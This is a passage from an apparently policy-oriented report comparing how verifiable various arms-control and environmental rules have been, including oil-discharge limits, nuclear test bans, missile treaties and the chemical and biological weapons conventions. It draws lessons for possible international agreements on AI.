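The equipment rule gave owners few chances to cheat. By Mitchell's count, a tanker making ten voyages a year could break the discharge limit 300 times in a thirty-year working life, but it could break the equipment rule only once, when it was built or refitted. The owner would also have needed the cooperation of the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society (a private body that surveys ships and certifies their construction), because all three would have known about missing ballast tanks before the ship sailed.

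Discharges happened at night in the middle of an ocean, and patrols that found a slick often could not tell which ship had left it or whether it had exceeded 60 litres per mile. The limit for a whole voyage was easier to check in principle, because a tanker that arrived at a loading port with perfectly clean tanks must have dumped its residue on the way. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting countries, which cared little about pollution and risked losing business to neighbours that did not inspect. One industry expert told Mitchell there was no record of any prosecution under that limit.

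Punishments for breaking the discharge and equipment rules differed just as much. A government that caught a ship discharging oil on the high seas had to send the evidence to the country where the ship was registered. That country earned fees from the registration, and fewer than 15% of such referrals led to a fine. The average fine across all countries never exceeded $7,000. If a ship lacked the required equipment, an insurer could refuse to cover it and any port could detain it. Detention cost the owner several thousand dollars a day. Oil-importing countries had a reason to enforce the equipment rule because their voters disliked oil on beaches, and their port inspectors were already boarding ships for safety checks.

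The equipment rule succeeded because people who wanted to enforce it had the means and the legal power to do so. Owners who paid for segregated tanks could also be confident that their competitors were paying too, whereas captains who obeyed the discharge limits had good reason to think that others were breaking them.

This is strong evidence that the design of a rule affects compliance, but weaker evidence for positive obligations in general. MARPOL also required captains to record every discharge in a book and show it to inspectors. Few captains were likely to write down evidence against themselves, and governments came to rely on ships and aircraft instead. Both the equipment and the record book were positive obligations, but inspectors could check only the equipment without trusting the captain.

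### Nuclear tests

The discharge limits allowed some oil, so an inspector who saw oil in the water could not assume a violation. A total ban would remove that difficulty, which is one reason to prefer red lines to thresholds. Nuclear testing is a useful case to examine because governments have tried a partial ban, a numerical limit and a complete ban on it.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but monitors could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. They therefore banned the tests they could detect from outside each other's territory and left underground tests legal. The treaty has no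 inspection system, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere since.

The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, but this clause worked less well. Some American and Soviet tests leaked, and the two governments argued for years about whether particular leaks were violations. Both clauses are prohibitions, but an explosion in the atmosphere is unmistakable, while governments can dispute how much radioactive gas counts as a violation and where it came from.

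In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It was no longer enough to detect an explosion, because somebody also had to work out its size. Seismologists estimate this from the magnitude of the waves, *m*, using a relation of roughly this form:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

Here *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the local rock. The hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so *a* was higher there. If *b* is 0.75 and an analyst sets *a* too low by 0.3, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like an illegal one of about 380.

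The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, judged the Soviet tests to be consistent with the limit. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed to let each other measure large tests on site. Both sides probably complied for most of that time, but the limit still led to years of accusations.

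The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear explosions of any yield, so nobody has to estimate whether a test exceeded a limit such as 150 kilotons. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the treaty's monitoring system has about 300 stations that detect the acoustic waves and airborne particles from explosions. The system detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

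Even a complete ban has a practical threshold, the smallest explosion that the stations can detect. American officials have accused Russia of conducting experiments with a tiny nuclear yield, far below what distant sensors would reliably detect. On-site inspections might help settle such a dispute, but they can't begin until the treaty enters into force, and Baker judged that it was not on track to do so. For tests of military size, the complete ban is therefore much easier to check than the 150-kiloton limit, but for the smallest tests it is about as hard.

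### Missiles

The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and the submarines that carried launch tubes, but not the warheads inside a missile. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, so neither had to admit inspectors.

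The two countries largely kept to the agreed numbers, but those numbers soon became a poorer measure of the danger. Both countries fitted several separately aimed warheads to each missile and added thousands of warheads without building new silos. Negotiators had limited a quantity that was easy to see but only loosely related to what they feared. Segregated ballast tanks were a better thing to regulate, because a ship that has them no longer mixes its ballast water with oil.

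The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Earlier in the talks, they had planned to let each side keep 100 warheads on these missiles. Dropping that exception made the treaty easier to verify, because after the deadline even one missile of a banned type was a violation, wherever anyone found it.

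Even so, the ban needed close inspection, because some legal missiles looked like illegal ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk went on making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors watched the factory gates until 2001 to check what came out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Hickey drew a similar lesson from the INF Treaty in 2024, arguing that verifying limits on AI will require technical ways to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones. Telling the two apart is especially hard in biology, since a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as an essay in War on the Rocks notes.

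The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty collapsed over a dispute about a missile's range. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. By the later American account, Russia tested it to long range from a fixed launcher and to shorter range from a mobile launcher. The treaty allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres. A photograph of a missile does not show its range, and the United States could not publish all its evidence without revealing how it had obtained it. The United States withdrew in 2019.

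Detection therefore worked, but compliance still failed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside authority can force a state to obey an arms control agreement, so states mostly rely on the threat that others will build the weapon too. A rule that is easy to check makes that threat more credible, but it cannot help much once a government has decided it would rather have the weapon.

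#### How START checked a limit

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 and New START of 2010 left both countries with large legal arsenals. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so an inspector who found a missile at a Russian base learned almost nothing about whether Russia was complying. To prove directly that Russia had too many missiles and bombers, the Americans would have had to count more than 700 of them at about the same time.

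The negotiators dealt with this problem by adding duties. Each country had to declare how many weapons it had and where, give each missile and bomber an identifying number, and notify the other when one moved or left service. Under New START, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts first said how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design.

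With these duties in place, inspectors could prove a violation from a single missile. If it carried five warheads and the hosts had declared three, the declaration was false, whatever the national total. Inspectors also did not need to check every missile. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors checked ten at random each year. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, after one year and about 88% after two. A government that expected its rival to react strongly might well consider cheating too risky.

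Under START's simpler counting rule, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. This was less accurate, but it reduced the need to look inside the missiles. Scher and colleagues note that START inspectors still made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

Baker found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START or New START, or in the monitoring network for nuclear tests. Some earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations. The record is encouraging but limited, since it includes at most a few known attempts at serious cheating and would omit any violation that nobody discovered. Baker also notes that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

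New START also showed how much such a system depends on continuing cooperation. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In January 2023 the US State Department found Russia in breach of its duty to allow inspections. That breach was obvious at once, but it left the department unable to confirm that Russia had complied throughout 2022 with the prohibition on exceeding the warhead limit.

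Russia suspended its participation the next month, alleging American violations (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The treaty expired in February 2026. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) cites the START treaties as evidence that agreements between two countries can avoid gridlock but may break down after events such as the invasion of Ukraine. Satellites can still count silos without Russia's help, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries.

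### Warships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and limited the size and guns of individual ships, but it had no inspections. Governments had to report the new battleships they began building, and the other governments largely had to trust the stated tonnage.

The limits on the number of battleships held up fairly well, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. Navies put more effort into getting around the other limits. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the major navies built cruisers up to the maximum size and gun caliber. Aircraft carriers below 10,000 tons did not count as carriers, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to displace less than that. Another treaty closed this gap in 1930, before the ship was finished.

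Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit and declared them as legal. An attaché could count the cruisers in a harbour but could not tell how much they weighed. Finke says that several parties violated the treaty, some only in spirit and others outright, before Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

A total ban on cruisers would have been easier to check than a limit of 10,000 tons per ship, but it would have been very hard to negotiate because every naval power relied on cruisers to protect its trade. The INF Treaty could ban an entire class of missiles partly because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

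### What makes a rule easy to check

The easiest rules to check concerned visible objects or events, required inspectors to look in only a few places, and allowed one good observation to prove a violation. Very few rules had all three advantages. The table sorts the main examples by form and treats a limit as a prohibition on anything above the stated number.

| Rule | Form | What one observation could prove | Record |
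|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Total prohibition | A violation | None by the three original parties since 1963 |
| No radioactive debris across borders | Total prohibition | A leak, but not always a violation | Repeated disputes |
| No intermediate-range missiles | Total prohibition | A violation, if the type or range was known | Held for over 20 years, then failed |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Prohibition above a limit | An explosion of uncertain size | Probably obeyed, but long disputed |
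| Limits on oil discharges | Prohibition above a limit | Often only that some ship had leaked oil | Often broken |
| New START's warhead limit | Prohibition above a limit, with duties | A false declaration | No known major breach while inspections ran |
| Segregated ballast tanks | Positive obligation | A violation | 98% compliance where compulsory |
| Recording oil discharges | Positive obligation | Little, unless the captain was honest | Weak as a means of detection |

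There are strong and weak examples of both prohibitions and positive obligations, so the distinction is a poor predictor of how well a rule works. It matters more whether the rule is a total ban or a limit. Under a total ban, a single sighting of the banned thing is evidence of a violation, provided that it does not resemble something legal. A limit requires somebody to measure or count, and the parties can argue about the result.

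Duties were consistently useful for making limits checkable. New START's warhead limit would have been nearly impossible to verify without declarations and inspections. The chemical weapons treaty and nuclear safeguards also use declarations to give inspectors something definite to check. But a declaration covers only what a government chooses to declare. Tankers were easy to check because they all eventually had to enter a port, but nothing similar brings a secret laboratory or data centre into inspectors' view.

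This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to limit chips and training compute, which inspectors can count, instead of a model's abilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way of detecting harmful behaviour in advance. This problem would affect both a ban on deceptive models and a duty to keep models honest.

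Requiring something that inspectors can count may not prevent the harm. Ships, for example, now also have to treat their ballast water so that it does not carry living organisms from one sea to another. Marine Link, a shipping trade publication, reported a study of 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the standard for microbes and the smallest organisms, but almost half the samples contained too many larger ones, and the results had not improved as the industry gained experience. An inspector who checked only that each ship had a treatment system would have missed this. The same could happen with a duty to test AI models or install a shutdown mechanism, if inspectors checked only that a company had a test or mechanism and not whether it worked.

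## How does the chemical weapons treaty combine a ban with declarations and inspections?

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids people to hold toxic chemicals for a hostile purpose, but inspectors cannot observe a purpose. The drafters therefore added duties to declare factories, stocks and quantities, which inspectors can check. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism to stop AI training runs above a compute threshold, and names the convention as one of the models for it.

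Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva between 1972 and 1992 and opened it for signature in January 1993, according to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database. It entered into force in April 1997. Inspection was one of the main obstacles to agreement, because the Soviet Union resisted intrusive visits until 1987. The convention now has 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

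### A ban on purposes

In Article I, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, each party promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Each party also promises not to prepare to use them or help anyone else to do so, and to destroy the chemical weapons it already has. The earlier Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only use in war, and many governments joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind.

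Article II counts any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. This definition, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, applies whether or not the convention lists the chemical, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. A waterworks can keep a cylinder of chlorine to purify drinking water, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if an air force intends to drop it on a village.

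The words about type and quantity reduce the need to prove intent. A laboratory might hold a few milligrams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but a government with ten tonnes of it could not plausibly give the same explanation. Industry uses toxic chemicals in enormous amounts, so a chemical treaty could hardly presume the worst about every large stock in the way that the draft by Scher and colleagues does about unauthorised AI development.

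### Destroying the old stocks

A new party must declare its chemical weapons and the factories that made them within 30 days, according to the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. Inspectors then check the inventory and watch while the weapons are destroyed.

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The original deadline for destroying it was 2007, and the convention allowed extensions only until 2012. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin.

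Missing the deadline clearly breached an obligation of result, but in 2011 the other parties voted to let the destruction continue under extra reporting, with only Iran against. This was probably sensible. Inspectors could see that both countries were destroying their weapons, so other governments could tell that they were late rather than cheating. Much of the delay came from cost and from local opposition to burning nerve agents.

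The 72,304 tonnes exclude the munitions that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

### The three schedules

Industry needed different treatment, since nobody wanted to close it down or inspect every site that handled a toxic chemical. The convention therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Each schedule has its own thresholds for declaration and inspection:

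| Group | Examples | What a state must declare | Which sites get routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Production, except under 100 grams a year in a research or medical laboratory | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, BZ | Sites that make, process or consume more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites above ten times the declaration threshold |
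| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals, on no schedule | Many pesticides and solvents | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year |

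A country may also hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. The last row covers factories that make nothing on the lists, because a plant with the right equipment could switch to making weapons. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain one or more of these elements.

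Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice before visiting a site for Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples. At a Schedule 2 site they also look for signs that anyone has made a Schedule 1 chemical.

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making unlisted chemicals. Governments had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites by the early 2010s, so inspectors visit only a small share of them each year. Between 1997 and the early 2010s, inspectors completed more than 5,000 inspections of all kinds, over half of them at sites connected with weapons.

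### Following one chemical

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes. It is also one chemical step away from mustard gas, and Iraq used it for that purpose in the 1980s. It belongs to Schedule 2, with a declaration threshold of one tonne a year and an inspection threshold of ten. Different rules apply depending on who has it and why:

- An ink maker uses 800 kg a year. This is legal, and nobody has to declare it.
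- A larger ink maker uses 5 tonnes. Its government must declare the site, but inspectors do not visit routinely.
- A third uses 20 tonnes. Its government must declare the site and admit inspectors.
- A government leaves that third site out of its declaration. It has broken a duty even if all 20 tonnes went into ink.
- A trader ships a drum of pure thiodiglycol to a buyer in a country outside the convention. The convention has forbidden this since 2000, whatever the buyer wants it for.
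- An army stores 500 kg in order to make mustard gas. It has broken the ban in Article I, although an ink maker could use the same amount without telling anyone.

So the thresholds limit industry's paperwork but do not permit any amount for weapons. But routine inspectors would be unlikely to find the army's 500 kg, because they visit declared sites. Finding it would depend on intelligence, a defector or a special inspection.

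If a private group stored the 500 kg, the case would depend on national criminal law. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), Fernando Arias counted 131 parties with comprehensive legislation and 62 with partial laws or none. Those 62 governments accepted the ban but have not fully met their duty to apply it to their own people.

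The rules on tear gas leave a different gap. Police may use CS, the most common type, to control riots, but Article I forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Each party must declare the riot control chemicals it holds but does not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot verify that only the police use them. At Ukraine's request, OPCW teams made three technical visits, and laboratories confirmed CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected along the front line. The teams did not determine who had used it because Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemical.

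### Challenge inspections

If any party has suspicions about an undeclared site, Article IX lets it request an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. Meanwhile, they can check vehicles leaving the site. The host may cover equipment and restrict access to some rooms to protect secrets, but it must then make a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Negotiators call this managed access. The United States had proposed much freer access in 1984, but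 it became more cautious once the Soviet Union accepted the principle and American officials had to consider inspections of their own secret sites.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force. A state that requested one might have to reveal how it learned about the site, and would risk a request in return. The suspected state might remove the evidence in the four and a half days before inspectors got inside, and could then treat a clean result as proof of innocence. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, an effect nobody can measure, but a government planning to cheat now has little reason to expect one.

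States have preferred milder steps. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, used another part of Article IX to ask Sudan for clarification about alleged chemical attacks in its civil war. Sudan replied, and the governments entered a dialogue under the Executive Council. In March 2026 Arias told the council that the OPCW's staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

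### New poisons

The treaty's general-purpose criterion bans a new poison as soon as somebody makes it for a forbidden purpose, but the schedules cover it only after governments add it. Adding a chemical to the schedules triggers the duties to declare it and admit inspectors.

In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after coming into contact with the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. No Novichok was on the treaty's schedules of chemicals at the time, but using one to kill people already counted as using a chemical weapon.

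Changing the schedules is easier than amending the convention's articles, which any single party can block by voting no at an amendment conference. For a technical change, the Executive Council makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide together. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichoks in October 2018. Russia objected and offered its own list. In November 2019 the parties adopted both the Western proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus. The additions, the first change to the schedules since 1997, took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

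Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. Navalny recovered, then died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog, had killed him. Russia rejected the accusation. The schedules do not list epibatidine either, but according to the OPCW, Arias told the five governments that Article II covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory.

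Listing a chemical is still useful because it obliges honest governments to report production, gives inspectors a reason to look for the chemical and helps customs officers stop shipments. A state that makes poison for assassins will not declare it, whether or not it is listed. A slow update to the list therefore mainly weakens monitoring, since the legal ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

Parties can also settle how an existing rule applies without changing its text. In 2021 a majority of them decided that police use of airborne chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, is inconsistent with the convention. The decision ruled out the argument that such chemicals are a kind of riot control agent.

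### Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had carried the most dangerous of them out of the country by June 2014, and inspectors eventually verified the destruction of the whole declared stock, a substantial success in the middle of a civil war.

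But the declaration was false. OPCW staff began reporting gaps in 2014 and eventually identified 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. Syrian forces also continued their chemical attacks, using sarin from the hidden part of the programme and chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules. OPCW investigators have attributed several attacks to the Syrian military. In January 2026 they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people they could identify. The OPCW took more than nine years to name those responsible, partly because Bashar al-Assad's government never let the investigators into the country.

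Syria broke both the ban and the duty to declare. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon clearly covered chlorine bombs. Inspectors noticed the problem but could not find the hidden weapons without access to the right sites. Enforcement was much weaker than the definition or the inspections. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that members can suspend a state's privileges and refer grave cases to the UN. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017, and Russia ended a joint UN–OPCW investigation later that year by vetoing its renewal. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021.

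In 2018, the convention's member states gave the OPCW the power to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but it has no standing power to do so elsewhere. Investigators and governments have documented other uses of chemical weapons since the convention entered into force, including Islamic State's use of mustard gas in Iraq and the use of VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, in Malaysia in 2017. The United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical, in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusation.

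Assad's fall in December 2024 gave inspectors much better access. They learned of more than 100 locations that might have belonged to the weapons programme, and former officials told them where to look. Even so, evidence disappeared. In August 2025 Syrian experts told the inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the new authorities to keep them in place, but they were gone when the team arrived in January 2026. According to the OPCW, Syrian officials said somebody had taken the cylinders to a scrapyard in December, and the government opened an investigation.

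The inspectors had more success later in the year. In May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, Newsday reported. Its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reported the destruction of the first chemical missile in November.

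The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, as Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*. The 2021 decision had made this conditional on measures that Syria had still not completed in November 2025. Governments evidently chose to reward cooperation before the work was finished. That seems reasonable because the new government inherited the weapons, but it also shows how much enforcement depends on political judgement.

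A lack of money is now the most immediate threat to the inspections. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the destruction work in Syria may have to stop.

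## What do biological weapons and biosafety rules show about bans and duties kept apart?

Two sets of international rules on dangerous biology barely overlap. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Separate health and biosafety rules require governments and laboratories to report outbreaks, get consent before shipping modified organisms and contain dangerous microbes, but they don't ban possession of biological weapons.

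### A ban without inspectors

In Article I of the BWC, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, for example, but not to fill bombs. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chemical treaty adopted much the same test twenty years after the BWC.

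The convention does contain a few duties. Parties had nine months to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful use, and they must enforce the ban at home and consult one another about problems. But they don't have to declare their laboratories, prove that they destroyed any weapons or admit visitors. The convention's support office has a staff of three, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022).

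A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for an inquiry.

The BWC has 189 parties, and none has ever used its withdrawal clause, as Finke notes. Membership is a weak sign of success, because a government that wanted biological weapons could stay in the convention with little risk of being caught.

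### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Around the time the convention entered into force in 1975, Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid weapons work behind research on vaccines and drugs. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

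In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but the convention gave it no right to visit the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first considered the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 he and his colleagues were able to interview families in Sverdlovsk and map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock had died farther along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain.

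By then a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and described the programme to British intelligence. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended a few years later in disputes over access, and no foreigners got into the main Russian military laboratories.

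Other governments therefore learned about the largest known violation of the BWC from an accident and a defector. The ban may still have discouraged other countries. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that germ weapons never became as widespread as many feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. That is plausible, but germ weapons are also hard to control on a battlefield, which gave armies another reason to do without them.

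### The protocol that failed

In 1991, alarmed by Iraq's biological weapons, the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including searches of scientific journals, satellite photographs and trade data. They reported in 1993 that combinations of these measures would strengthen the convention, although some of the technology had shortcomings or was hard to buy.

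Diplomats then negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. It would have made governments declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, and would have created an organisation to visit declared sites and investigate suspected violations. In spring 2001 the draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian chair, proposed a compromise text. The United States rejected it that July, and the negotiations collapsed.

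The American government said that the protocol would be ineffective and worried about exposing its biodefence secrets. American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Revill and colleagues cite Nikita Smidovich, a former weapons inspector, who thought that chemical companies had accepted inspections partly out of guilt about their industry's role in chemical weapons, a history that biotechnology companies did not share.

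The protocol might well have failed even with American support. In May 2001, China, Iran, Pakistan and four other countries had asked to go back to the bracketed text. Revill and colleagues, two of whom took part in the talks, say other major powers shared some of the American concerns.

### Voluntary reports

Without a protocol, the parties rely on annual reports that they first agreed to exchange in 1986. Each government is supposed to describe relevant laboratories, vaccine factories and other activities. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counted 106 reports in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by mid-August 2025. Even the 2024 figure is only about 60% of the membership, and governments face no penalty for failing to report.

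The parties last updated the forms in 2011, a year before scientists published the gene-editing method CRISPR. The reports contain too little detail to judge compliance. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also describes doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many reports. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s without admitting it had a weapons programme.

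The exercise has some value for honest governments. Officials collecting the information may discover laboratories they did not know about, or talk to other ministries for the first time.

### Verification returns to the agenda

In 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision.

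The United States appeared to change its position in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant", and that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be for verification but none expected it to fill the gap by itself. AI might help analysts search publications for signs of a secret programme, but it could not give inspectors access to closed sites.

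Very little followed. The United States submitted no working paper to the December meetings, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a commentary by a long-time observer of the convention. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December instead. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, suggested using AI to complete the annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures".

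The parties' annual meeting opened and closed that same day after Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

In February 2026 the working group agreed that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. The United States wanted those discussions to cover only the ban and the duty to destroy weapons. Many governments wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the convention's promises of scientific cooperation. In August the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding".

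By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. Russia and Iran had been the main objectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the last session failed. That session opened on 7 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates by video that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Even if delegates adopt the whole report, they will have agreed only to discuss verification further, whereas the 2001 draft would have provided for inspections.

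### Is verification impossible?

American officials have argued for years that nobody can verify the ban on biological weapons. In *Remarks at the USG side event*, Poblete (2018) argued that a government does not necessarily need special munitions, equipment for filling them or bulk stocks of germs to have a useful weapon. If inspectors find none of these, their judgement often comes down to intent.

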